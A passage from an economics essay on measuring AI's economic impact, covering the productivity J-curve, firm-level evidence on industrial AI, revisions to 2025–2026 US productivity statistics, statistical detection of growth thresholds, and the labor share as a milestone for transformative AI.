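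The comparison makes AI adoption look stronger than it is in one respect. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars in 1984, so using one usually reflected a serious decision to buy it, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free.

Comparing AI with electricity requires a different measure, because the share of factory power reflects how much work a technology does. The closest equivalent for AI is the share of work hours in which people use it. Bick and his colleagues put that at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. AI was therefore about where electric motors were in 1899, when they supplied 5% of factory power, but its share was rising much faster. Electricity's share grew by about 18% a year over the following decade, whereas AI's grew by 39% in nine months. However, an hour with a chatbot open is not equivalent to an hour of motor power, and in some of those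 hours people may be adding AI to unchanged ways of working, as factories did when they used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

A lack of equipment delayed electrification. In 1909, factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity on site, because power companies could not yet supply enough. By contrast, offices that adopt AI already have computers and an internet connection, and they don't have to demolish a working building.

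AI might also do part of the reorganizing, which electric motors could not. Devine describes how power companies supplied engineers to help factories convert. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and provided free engineering and installation, but the number of engineers limited how many factories it could help. If AI agents can read a firm's old software, write the connections to a new system and test them, the number of available engineers matters much less.

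Some uses of AI need no reorganization. A publisher that buys finished illustrations from outside can switch to AI-made ones the same day, whereas one that gives its own illustrators an AI tool has to train them and change how they work. AI may therefore spread slowly where it helps employees and very quickly where it replaces something a firm already buys as a finished product.

Latecomers can also adopt a technology faster by copying the pioneers. Britain was slow to build a national grid, but by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to Britain adopting a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. Similarly, once a few insurers have worked out how to run a claims department with AI, the others could follow quickly. But British productivity didn't catch up in the same way, so fast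 copying may not guarantee large gains.

### Reasons to expect a long one

Much of the delay in electrification came from factors other than the motors themselves. Damron attributes late adoption partly to the need for innovations in power transmission and financial markets. David and Wright also point to schools. American factories could hire high school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain let apprenticeships decline without adequately replacing them.

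Baily and colleagues mention regulation, political resistance to job losses and AI's enormous energy needs as obstacles that could delay productivity gains from AI. Questions of liability could also delay them, and managers may resist reorganizations that shrink their own departments. Somebody has to make decisions about these issues, though more capable models might help people prepare for them.

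Physical steps limit the gains even where firms adopt AI immediately. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients: two years of research that AI could do, and eight years of trials and manufacturing. Even if AI cut the research time to zero, the drug would still take eight years. A better AI would not reduce that further unless it also shortened the trials or manufacturing.

Early results for generative AI fit a similar delay. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using it saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Factory owners in the 1890s would probably have said the same about their electric motors. But firms using a technology that never raised productivity much would probably say so too, so the survey can't show whether the gains are delayed or will stay small.

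David and Wright warned against using the history of electricity to predict the effects of computers. They argued that it could show that disappointment was premature in 1990, but not that a surge had to come, or when. The same caution applies to predicting a shorter delay for AI from the dates of earlier technologies, because whether the delays have shrunk depends on the starting date chosen for computers. Crafts estimates that steam made an appreciable contribution to British growth only in the railway age, which began in 1830, 61 years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine. Electricity took 36 years, from 1883 to 1919. Counting from the microprocessor in 1971, computers took 24 years, until 1995, and the delays seem to shrink. Counting from around 1951, when the first commercial computers went on sale, they took 44 years, longer than electricity.

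## The productivity J-curve: why measured productivity can fall first

Paul David suggested that the effort of reorganizing a firm around computers could itself depress measured productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modeled this effect formally in *The Productivity J-Curve*. In their model, a firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its processes, train its staff and develop new products. This work is an investment because it should raise output for years, but statisticians mostly don't count it as one. If a firm's own staff spend a month redesigning its warehouse, statisticians record their wages but no output, whereas they would count a machine the firm bought as output of its manufacturer.

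Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are building these uncounted assets, and too high once the assets start to add to output. On a graph, the error falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

### Where the error comes from

Uncounted investment distorts both the output and the capital figures that go into total factor productivity (TFP) growth:

1. Let *Y* be measured output and *I* the investment that statisticians miss. The economy really produces *Y* + *I*.
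2. If *I* grows at a rate of *g*ᵢ, the statistics miss output growth of (*I* ÷ *Y*) × *g*ᵢ. Measured TFP growth is too low by that amount.
3. Earlier uncounted investment has built up a stock of uncounted capital, which contributes *R* to output each year. If the stock grows at a rate of *g*ₖ, it adds (*R* ÷ *Y*) × *g*ₖ to output growth. Statisticians don't know about this capital, so they attribute the growth to TFP, which makes measured TFP growth too high by that amount.
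4. The total error is the difference between the two:

Measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (*R* ÷ *Y*) × *g*ₖ − (*I* ÷ *Y*) × *g*ᵢ

Suppose that early on, uncounted investment equals 2% of output and grows by 30% a year, while uncounted capital contributes 1% of output and grows by 35%. Years later, the investment has leveled off at 4% of output, while the capital contributes 5% and still grows by 5% a year. The errors are:

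Early: (1% × 35%) − (2% × 30%) = −0.25 percentage points

Late: (5% × 5%) − (4% × 0%) = +0.25 percentage points

If true TFP growth was 1% a year throughout, statisticians would report 0.75% in the early period and 1.25% in the late one.

The missed investment matters more at first because firms pay for a redesign immediately but get the returns over many years. If they increase such spending by $10 billion, counted output is $10 billion lower that year than it would have been. At a return of 25% a year, the new assets add only $2.5 billion. Once spending levels off, it no longer holds back output growth, but the assets keep growing and adding to output. Eventually the assets and the spending grow at the same rate, and the two errors roughly cancel.

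### One firm's redesign

Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours a year and make 100 units. For two years, they spend 10 hours each year redesigning the work around AI and make 90 units in the other 90 hours. Once the new system starts, they make 120 units in 100 hours. The table counts 10 hours of redesign as 10 units, the output the staff would otherwise have made in that time.

| Year | Units made | Redesign | Total produced | Reported change in output per hour | Change including redesign |
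|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 120 | +33% | +20% |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0% | 0% |

Measured productivity would fall by 10% in the first year and stay at that level in the second, although the staff were producing as much as ever. In the third year it would rise by 33%, although total production would rise by only 20%. A milestone of 25% growth in a single year would be met only because the second year's figure was too low.

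Only part of that jump is a gain in efficiency. Of the 30 extra units in year 3, 10 come from staff returning to production. The redesign reduced output by 20 units in all, so if such investments normally return 25% a year, another 5 units are the return on that investment. The remaining 15 are a true rise in TFP, but the statistician would count all 30 as TFP growth.

The dip is much shallower across an economy, since firms don't all reorganize at once. Suppose that every year, firms that produce 10% of output begin a redesign like this one, and that productivity otherwise grows by 2% a year. Reported growth would halve to about 1% for the first two years of the transformation, whereas growth including the redesign work would stay at 2%. Both would then rise to about 4%.

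### Estimating hidden investment from share prices

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock market values to estimate investment that nobody had recorded. Investors pay for everything that will earn a company money, including trained staff and good procedures that don't appear in its accounts. If a company owns $1 million more in computers than a similar one and its stock market value is $10 million higher, the other $9 million may be the value of the training and procedures it has developed to use the computers.

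Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) had described the method in a working paper with the same title. Using data on publicly held US companies from 1961 to 2017, they compared each company's market value with its total assets and its accumulated spending on research and development (R&D). An extra dollar of assets was associated with about one dollar more of market value, and an extra dollar of accumulated R&D with about two to three. They had no similar data on companies' computers and software, so they relied on a 2002 study that had found about $12 of market value per dollar of computer investment, and used a slightly lower figure of $10.

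With hidden investment in computer hardware and software included, US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, according to the 2021 article. The working paper had put the difference at 22%, with R&D also included. Its estimates show the three kinds of investment at different stages:

- *R&D* hardly affected the error, because companies had invested in it steadily for decades. Hidden investment was large, but the uncounted spending and the uncounted capital grew at similar rates.
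- *Hardware* investment had slowed, so official TFP growth in 2016 was about 0.2 percentage points too high.
- *Software* investment was still growing quickly, which made official TFP growth about 0.9 points too low by the end of 2016.

These estimates are very uncertain. The $12 figure has a standard error of about $4, so the true value could plausibly be from $4 to $20. Each dollar of measured investment comes with $9 of hidden investment if the value is $10, but only $3 if it is $4, which would make the adjustment about a third as large.

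Productivity growth slowed after the computer boom, with declines after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, according to Syverson (2022), in slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*. The working paper's estimates don't support the J-curve as an explanation for this slowdown. Official US TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. With hidden investment included, it fell by more, from 2.53% to 0.85%. Omitting hidden investment made the official figures too low in both periods, especially the earlier one. That result assumes that a dollar of measured investment brought the same amount of hidden investment throughout.

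Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI could account for the slower growth of the 2010s. Matching the earlier growth rate would have taken another $107 billion of output in 2017, while companies' measured AI investment was about $26 billion to $39 billion. AI could explain the gap if each measured dollar came with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. The researchers found this plausible for 2017, but AI investment had been much too small to explain the slower growth in the preceding years.

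Estimating hidden investment in AI from share prices is risky. A company's market value can exceed its recorded assets because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic. The method assumes that markets price companies correctly, and the estimated value of R&D varied greatly from year to year along with the market. If investors bid up AI companies because they expect AI to transform the economy, the estimate of hidden investment will rise too. Using that estimate as evidence that a transformation is coming would be circular.

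### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual businesses. They helped the Census Bureau write questions about AI for a mandatory 2021 survey of factories, and linked the answers to production records for about 28,500 plants. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and the survivors to 2021. The AI in the study predates ChatGPT and includes machine vision, sales forecasting and software that predicts when equipment will fail. About 23% of plants used some of it in 2021.

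The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of how much AI it used, and measured differences between plants in standard deviations, a common unit for how much plants typically vary. They estimated the early loss in three ways.

Among plants in 2021 that were similar in size, industry, management, equipment and other technology, they found that those one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower TFP. They also compared each firm in 2017 with itself in 2012, when they assumed almost no firms used AI, and found a productivity loss of about 2%.

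The remaining estimate, a 44% loss in TFP, relies on the fact that plants used slightly more AI if their managers did *not* name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. If that answer affects productivity only through AI, researchers can use it to isolate AI's effect. But these plants were only 0.08 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. To estimate the effect of a full standard deviation, the method multiplies such differences, and any error in them, by about 12. With the usual margin of error, the loss could be anywhere from 13% to 65%.

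The 44% also applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were less digitized than average, so they probably had less data for AI to learn from. McElheran and colleagues don't consider the figure representative. The losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to the typical plant. In an abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, they claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but in the December 2025 version they write that they were not aiming for definitive causal estimates.

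McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity didn't predict its use of AI. This makes it less likely that AI looks harmful only because struggling plants turned to it. Plants that used more AI also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests real disruption.

The recovery was uneven. Among firms that survived to 2021, those one standard deviation higher on the AI index in 2017 increased employment by 0.8% more over the next four years, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. Their labor productivity grew by only 0.3% more, so on average they had recovered less than a fifth of the earlier 2% loss, although the two figures measure slightly different kinds of productivity.

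Young firms recovered best, with an estimated gain in labor productivity of about 2% for a one-year-old firm and 0.3% for a 25-year-old one. Firms that were trying to enter new markets also lost less at the start. Most of the losses were at plants at least 25 years old, and about half of those losses came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as having shop-floor staff review performance figures. Unlike an old factory, which may have decades of know-how to lose, a startup can design its work around AI from the beginning.

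These results depend partly on which firms survive. Suppose ten firms adopt AI, and five become 10% more productive and five 10% less, so the average effect is zero. If three of the weaker firms then close, the remaining seven are 4.3% more productive on average, which looks like a recovery even though no firm has improved since. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the later gains less reliably than the early losses, and that they don't know which year each firm adopted AI. They therefore can't show when the curve turns upward.

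McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip to real costs and "not just mismeasurement". In the example of the redesigned firm, by contrast, total production never fell. Better statistics could add the hours spent on a redesign back into output, but not the goods that a factory failed to make because its new system kept stopping the line, unless the stoppages taught the staff something of lasting value.

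It's also unclear how far these results apply to generative AI. A factory that installs machine vision may have to rearrange its production line, while an office can subscribe to a chatbot without reorganizing its work. That would make the dip smaller, but it might also reduce the later gain.

### Why flat productivity fits both views

A second firm spends the same 10 hours a year on redesign, but its new system turns out to be useless. It makes 100 units, then 90, 90 and 100 again. Its figures match the successful firm's until the end of the second year. A third firm uses AI only to polish its emails and makes 100 units every year. In an economy with all three kinds of firm, slow productivity growth could mean that many firms are in the middle of a successful redesign, that many redesigns are failing, or that few firms have tried one.

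Fruits and Stout (2026) similarly conclude in their review of the evidence, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, that flat national productivity figures fit both a technology with modest effects and an economy that is still adjusting, and that research hasn't settled which explanation is right. The J-curve is a good reason not to treat flat productivity as proof that AI does little. But flat productivity isn't a sign of a coming boom either, since a technology that never achieves much would also produce it.

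The theory also doesn't specify when productivity gains should appear. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* says that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity statistics. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy could cite such delays to explain away disappointing figures for decades.

One way to test this explanation is for firms to report how many staff hours they spend redesigning work, training people and preparing data for AI. The J-curve can hide a large gain only if these hours are a substantial and rising share of the total. For example, if they rose from 0.2% to 0.5% of all hours in a year, they could have reduced that year's measured productivity growth by only about 0.3 percentage points.

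Current evidence on this is thin. In the Census Bureau's survey, most firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it, which suggests little hidden investment. But workers' estimates of the time AI saved them rose by about half a percentage point of all work hours in the year to early 2026. If they had spent all that extra time on redesign and training, measured productivity growth would have been too low by about the same amount. Nobody has shown that they did. Even evidence of extensive reorganization would not show that it was working, because the firm with the useless system spent as many hours on it as the firm that succeeded.

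*Time since adoption* is more informative about success. If AI follows a J-curve, firms in their first year or two of serious use should be less productive than similar firms without AI, and firms in their fifth year should be more productive. If AI does little, the difference should stay small however long firms have used it. Researchers would need to know when each firm began using AI and for what, and would have to keep firms that closed in the sample. They would also have to account for improvements in AI, since a firm that started in 2026 had much better AI in its first year than one that started in 2023.

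Both sides could also make *dated predictions*. Among the skeptics, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates, by Fruits and Stout's account, that AI will raise TFP by less than 0.66% in total over ten years, a forecast that later figures could contradict. People who expect a J-curve could say how large the gain will be, which firms will have it and by when. Such a prediction could also serve as one of the reassessment triggers that Sarma and colleagues recommend.

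Suppose we predict that by the end of 2031, firms that have used AI in several business functions for five years will be at least 5% more productive than similar firms that haven't. Someone who expects a J-curve might give this a 60% chance, and a skeptic 10%. A gain of that size would then be six times as likely on the J-curve view as on the skeptic's (0.6 ÷ 0.1). Its absence would be only 2.25 times as likely on the skeptic's view as on the J-curve view (0.9 ÷ 0.4), because people who expect a J-curve also think the gain might come later. If they had been more confident that the gain would arrive by 2031, its absence would be stronger evidence against their view.

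## Productivity and growth figures as a threshold

Nobody yet collects the data needed to check a prediction about firms that have used AI for five years, but national figures on output and hours come out every quarter, and most growth-based definitions of transformative AI rely on them. US growth has lately been strong enough for some economists to see an effect of AI in it, but their case depends on small differences between figures that statisticians keep revising.

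### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Labor productivity in US businesses outside farming grew by 2.2% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output rose by 2.6% and hours worked by 0.4% in 2025. Less than three weeks after that estimate, the agency lowered the 2025 productivity figure to 2.1%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

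US productivity growth almost stopped in early 2026, then surged in the third quarter. On 8 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised third-quarter growth to an annual rate of 4.9%, from the 3.6% it had published a month earlier. The revision followed an upgrade to GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year, so output per hour rose by about 1.2% in those three months. It rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter.

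The agency also changed its figures for the three quarters before that. Quartz (2026) reported a larger cut for the first quarter of 2026 than economists had expected.

| Quarter | First estimate (annual rate) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

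These revisions averaged 0.9 percentage points, which could easily decide a bet, and two of the four were upward. The agency first put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9%, then raised it to 5.2% in March 2026. But in December 2026 it called the latest rate, 4.9%, the highest since 2020, so it must have lowered the 2025 figure after March. A milestone of 5% growth in one quarter would have been missed, then met, then missed again for the same quarter. Anyone who sets such a threshold has to specify which release counts.

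Total factor productivity (TFP) shows less sign of a boom. It grew by 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The average since 1987 is 0.9%. Of the 2.2% growth in labor productivity that the agency first reported for 2025, about 0.9 points came from more capital per hour worked and 0.4 from a more skilled or experienced workforce. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to a later agency breakdown carried by Targeted News Service.

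Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal define transformative AI by growth in total factor productivity (TFP) of three to five times the historical rate. With a historical average of 0.9%, the threshold is 2.7% to 4.5%. TFP grew by 3.9% in 2021, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, when businesses were reopening after the pandemic and ChatGPT did not yet exist. It fell by 1.1% the next year. If a single year were enough to meet the definition, transformative AI would have arrived in 2021.

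### Did AI raise productivity in 2025?

In February 2026, before the official figure for 2025 came out, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was now visible. He estimated that US productivity had grown by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, explains his reasoning. Revised data had lowered the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while early estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. Strong output from fewer workers than first reported implied that each worker had produced more. Brynjolfsson thought the economy was moving out of the investment phase of the J-curve and starting to benefit from that investment, though he said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm the trend.

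The official 2.1% is well below 2.7%, but part of the difference may come from the choice of period. Between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025, productivity rose by 2.5% on the revised figures. A bigger problem for the claim is that growth was faster in 2024, when far fewer firms used AI. Growth in 2025 was also no faster than the average of 2.2% a year since 1947, and it looks high mainly in comparison with the slow 2010s.

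The correction to the job count couldn't have made much difference either. It removed 403,000 jobs from the estimate, about 0.25% of the roughly 160 million on US payrolls, which adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in output per job. The hours figures may still be wrong, because they come mainly from a survey of employers that the agency corrects once a year. If the survey misses some workers, perhaps recent immigrants or staff at new firms, productivity looks higher than it is.

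The business cycle could also explain some of the growth. When sales weaken, firms often keep staff they expect to need later, so output per hour falls. It recovers when sales do, even without new technology. US productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022, then grew by 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.1% in the next three years. Those three years average 2.4%, but including 2022 lowers the average to 1.4%, the same rate Brynjolfsson gave for the past decade.

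A change in the mix of industries can also raise average output per hour. Suppose people work half their hours in restaurants, producing $50 an hour, and half in software, producing $100. If 2% of all hours move from restaurants to software, the average rises from $75 to $76, or 1.3%, even though output per hour hasn't changed in either industry.

Evidence from single industries avoids that problem. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, pointed out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity. These figures are better evidence than the national average because firms in the sector use AI heavily. But the firms also sell the equipment and services that other companies are buying for AI. A chip designer whose orders double can report far more output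 per employee even if its own staff never use AI.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, saw no trace of AI in the national data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. Productivity figures for four more quarters have since come out. Growth of 2.4% over the latest year is consistent with both Brynjolfsson's view that faster growth would last and a return to the postwar average.

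### Growth from building data centers

The Decoder also objected to Brynjolfsson's claim on the grounds that spending on AI infrastructure could explain the strong GDP growth. GDP includes investment, so a new data center counts when a company builds it, whether or not its computers ever replace anyone's work.

Imports reduce the effect, because GDP covers only what a country produces itself. Suppose that companies in a $30 trillion economy spend $300 billion more on data centers this year than last, and that $180 billion of the increase pays for imported chips and servers:

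Contribution of investment = $300 billion ÷ $30 trillion = 1.0 percentage point

Contribution after subtracting imports = ($300 billion − $180 billion) ÷ $30 trillion = 0.4 percentage points

If the economy grew by 2.5%, data centers would account for 40% of growth before subtracting imports and 16% after. A headline about AI spending "driving" the economy could be based on either figure.

This contribution lasts only while spending keeps rising. If companies spend the same amount on data centers the next year, that spending adds nothing to growth, and if it falls back to its old level, it subtracts 0.4 points. A GDP milestone could therefore be met during a building boom and missed once the boom levels off, even as the finished data centers start doing useful work.

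The data center boom affects labor productivity less than GDP, because the people who build data centers add to hours worked as well as output. Labor productivity can still rise if the boom shifts work toward very profitable businesses such as chip design, or if the new equipment gives each worker more capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the least affected of the three, because statisticians subtract the contribution of capital.

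The capital figures show no surge so far. Growth in capital per hour worked added 0.9 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, down from 1.1 in 2024. Computers and other information processing equipment contributed 0.3 points to the 2.7% growth in capital in 2024, less than in either of the two years before. However, the 2025 estimate is preliminary and uses six broad asset types instead of the usual 90, so it could miss a shift toward servers.

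Indeed Hiring Lab cites an official analysis showing that software investment grew 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset. It suggests that this spending may be raising output per hour even while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) slows. If so, the spending would bring a milestone based on labor productivity closer, but not one based on TFP.

### How long a threshold takes to detect

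Policymakers can't always wait for years of data. Daly (2026) argues in *The AI Moment* that the Federal Reserve has to look for early indicators to get monetary policy right, although AI's effect on productivity is still uncertain. How soon an indicator can show that effect depends on how much growth varies without AI.

Suppose productivity normally grows by 2% a year, and ordinary fluctuations give annual growth a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An observer wants to know whether AI has raised the trend to 3% and will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm.

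1. Averaging over *n* years reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 ÷ √*n*.
2. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the average has to be at least 1.645 of these smaller standard deviations above 2%.
3. For an average of 3% to reach that level, *n* has to be at least (1.645 × 1.5 ÷ 1)², or 6.1 years.

If the trend rises to 10% instead, the 1 in the last step becomes 8, and one year of data is more than enough.

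Even six years would give the observer only a 50% chance of detecting a true 3% trend, because the measured average is as likely to fall below 3% as above it. An 80% chance requires replacing 1.645 with about 2.49, which lengthens the wait to 14 years. The wait also depends on the standard deviation, which was about 1.8 points from 2021 to 2025, mostly because of the fall in 2022. The table gives the years of data needed under each assumption, and a figure below 1 means a single year is enough.

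| New trend (was 2%) | 50% chance of detection, deviation of 1.5 | 80% chance, deviation of 1.5 | 80% chance, deviation of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.1 | 13.9 | 20.0 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

These estimated waits are optimistic because the calculation treats each year as independent, although booms and slumps often last several years. It also assumes that everyone agrees the old trend was 2%. An observer who started from the 1.5% average of 2007–2019 could declare a change much sooner than one who started from the postwar 2.2%. Quarterly figures don't help much because they are so volatile, jumping from 0.3% to 4.9% within 2026.

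Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from an increase that would be obvious within a year to one too small to detect in practice from growth figures. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, contrasts Amodei's projection of 10–20% annual growth with Acemoglu's estimate of 0.5% in total over a decade. Acemoglu's estimate comes to 0.05 points a year. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an observer would need about 2,400 years of data for an even chance of detecting an effect that small. Briggs and Kodnani expected a gain of 1.5 points a year, which would take about six years to detect with an 80% chance.

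Setting a low threshold and acting on the first year that meets it is faster but unreliable. If productivity grows at a trend rate of 2% and AI contributes nothing, growth would still reach 3% in about one year out of four, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten years is about 95%. With a 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm within ten years falls to about 21%. With a 10% threshold, it is practically zero, but growth that fast would fit five years of normal progress into one, and people would hardly need statistics to notice the change. The figures are also published late, with the first official estimate for 2025 appearing in March 2026.

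### What the national accounts miss

AI could also transform an economy in ways official figures don't record. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect conventional statistics to show a transformation only after long lags, because statisticians first have to update their classifications, surveys and even concepts.

*Free services* are the simplest gap in GDP. In May 2025, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4% of users were paying for that service. GDP leaves out most of the value the other users received. It can even fall when people do more for themselves. If someone prepares a tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300, household spending drops by $300 although the return still gets done.

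Quality is harder to measure. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its $20-a-month subscription with one that is twice as useful, at the same price. Statisticians should treat this as a fall in price and record more real output. To do that, they have to estimate how much better the new model is, and Coyle and Poquiz point out that standard price indexes often assume a product's features are stable. Assets that AI creates raise a similar problem. If statisticians value films at their production cost, one that cost $1 million to make with AI counts for a hundredth as much as one that cost $100 million, even if audiences like them equally.

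Productivity and growth figures mostly don't capture changes in how work is done inside firms. If a drug company kept buying legal and accounting services while it and its suppliers did most of their work with AI, its purchases and sales might look much the same. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the arrival of steam power, when such records would have shown more steam engines and more cotton but not the factory system that connected them. Detecting that system would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, if a manufacturer drafts its contracts with AI instead of hiring a law firm, the law firm's output falls and the manufacturer's productivity rises, so the gain from AI-written contracts appears in manufacturing.

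These gaps could hide a moderate effect but hardly an enormous one. Suppose free AI is worth $100 a month to each of 200 million Americans. That is $240 billion a year, or 0.8% of a $30 trillion economy. If this value had built up over three years, official figures would have understated growth by less than 0.3 percentage points a year. An error of that size matters when distinguishing 2% growth from 3%, but it is too small to hide growth of 10%.

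Official measures can also differ on the output they do include. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.4% in all nonfarm businesses but by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations, which produce about two-thirds of those businesses' output. If both figures were exactly right, productivity in the remaining third would have fallen by roughly 3%. The gap more likely reflects different methods, since the agency calculates the corporate figure from incomes and costs and the broader one from GDP. Only the corporate measure would have met a threshold of 4% productivity growth.

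### Bottlenecks

Growth can stay modest even if AI is very capable and the statistics are perfect, because the tasks that AI can't do limit total output. Suppose each unit of output takes 100 minutes of human work, and AI can learn to do 80 of those minutes but only people can do the other 20. If AI takes over its share at no cost, people can make five units in the time they used to need for one. Output can therefore rise fivefold at most, no matter how much faster or cheaper the AI becomes.

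The growth rate from a fivefold rise depends on how long the rise takes. Over 17 years, it comes to 10% a year, which would meet Nadella's threshold. Over 50 years, it comes to 3.3% a year, which would not, even though AI would end up doing 80% of the work. In either case, growth from this source then stops until AI can do some of the remaining tasks.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens when no such limit is left. He assumes that AGI makes it possible to do every kind of work with enough computing power, or *compute*, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, is essential to growth. The economy can keep growing without more *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or design.

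In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people kept one essential task to themselves, the output of everything else would grow while that task held it back, so it would pay to use some compute there too. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where it isn't worth the compute to replace them. If AI can do all the work, output becomes:

Output = *A* × (compute + human work, measured in the compute needed to replace it)

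*A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. Before full automation, production needs both people and machines, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Afterward, their contributions add together, and in the long run output grows as fast as compute.

Wages don't fall to zero, because a worker still saves the compute that would otherwise do the job. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. But they stop rising with the economy. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. If the economy also has 100 units of actual compute, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive 10%, and with 9,900 units 1%, although their pay has not changed.

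The main question is whether compute can replace people in every essential task. Restrepo argues that even if patients want a human therapist, enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, for instance with an AI that perfectly imitates the world's best therapists and is available at any hour. If he is wrong about even one essential kind of work, perhaps because the law requires a person to do it, that work remains a bottleneck and the people who do it could become very well paid.

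### Would labor's share of income be a better milestone?

The labor share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Under Restrepo's assumptions it falls toward zero, which makes it an attractive measure of whether the economy still needs human work. Growth can't show this because it also rises when AI makes people more productive without replacing them.

The US labor share is already at its lowest level in a series that begins in 1947. It was 53.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, reported 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter it was 52.7%.

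AI is only one possible reason for a fall in the labor share. The share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than the value of output, which can also happen when companies face less competition or workers have less bargaining power. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the latest year, and the labor share cannot show whether that came from automation, higher prices or a boom in demand. The figure also involves some guesswork, since statisticians assume that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

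The labor share can also fail to reflect automation, because very cheap AI, like farm machinery, earns only a small share of income however much work it does. In the example with 80 minutes of automated work, the labor share would stay close to 100% if firms compete. It falls only when AI can also do the remaining work, or when the owners of AI can charge far more than it costs to run.

Restrepo's own rough numbers suggest that even AGI might not lower the labor share at first. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the low end, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If somebody discovered tomorrow how to automate every job, but replacing a person took as much compute as a brain uses, the formula would still give workers more than 99.9% of income. If AI needed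 only a hundred-thousandth as much compute as a brain, workers would receive about 44%. The labor share would therefore depend on how much compute AGI needed and how much was available, and could stay high for years after the first system existed.

This makes the labor share a better sign of transformative AI than of AGI. A threshold of 40% would be far below any level in the US record, so an ordinary boom in profits would be unlikely to trigger it. But even at the pace of the past three quarters, about 1.5 points a year, the share would take almost nine years to fall that far. By then, workers' share of the economy's output would be about a quarter smaller than it is now, and a government that relies on taxing wages would already have felt the loss.

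## Building a milestone from several indicators

A labor share of 40% would be convincing evidence of a transformation, but the share could take most of a decade to fall that far. Other measures would change sooner but are weaker evidence. Combining several could help, provided that each is worded precisely enough for two people working independently to agree on whether it has been met.

### Writing a question that strangers can settle

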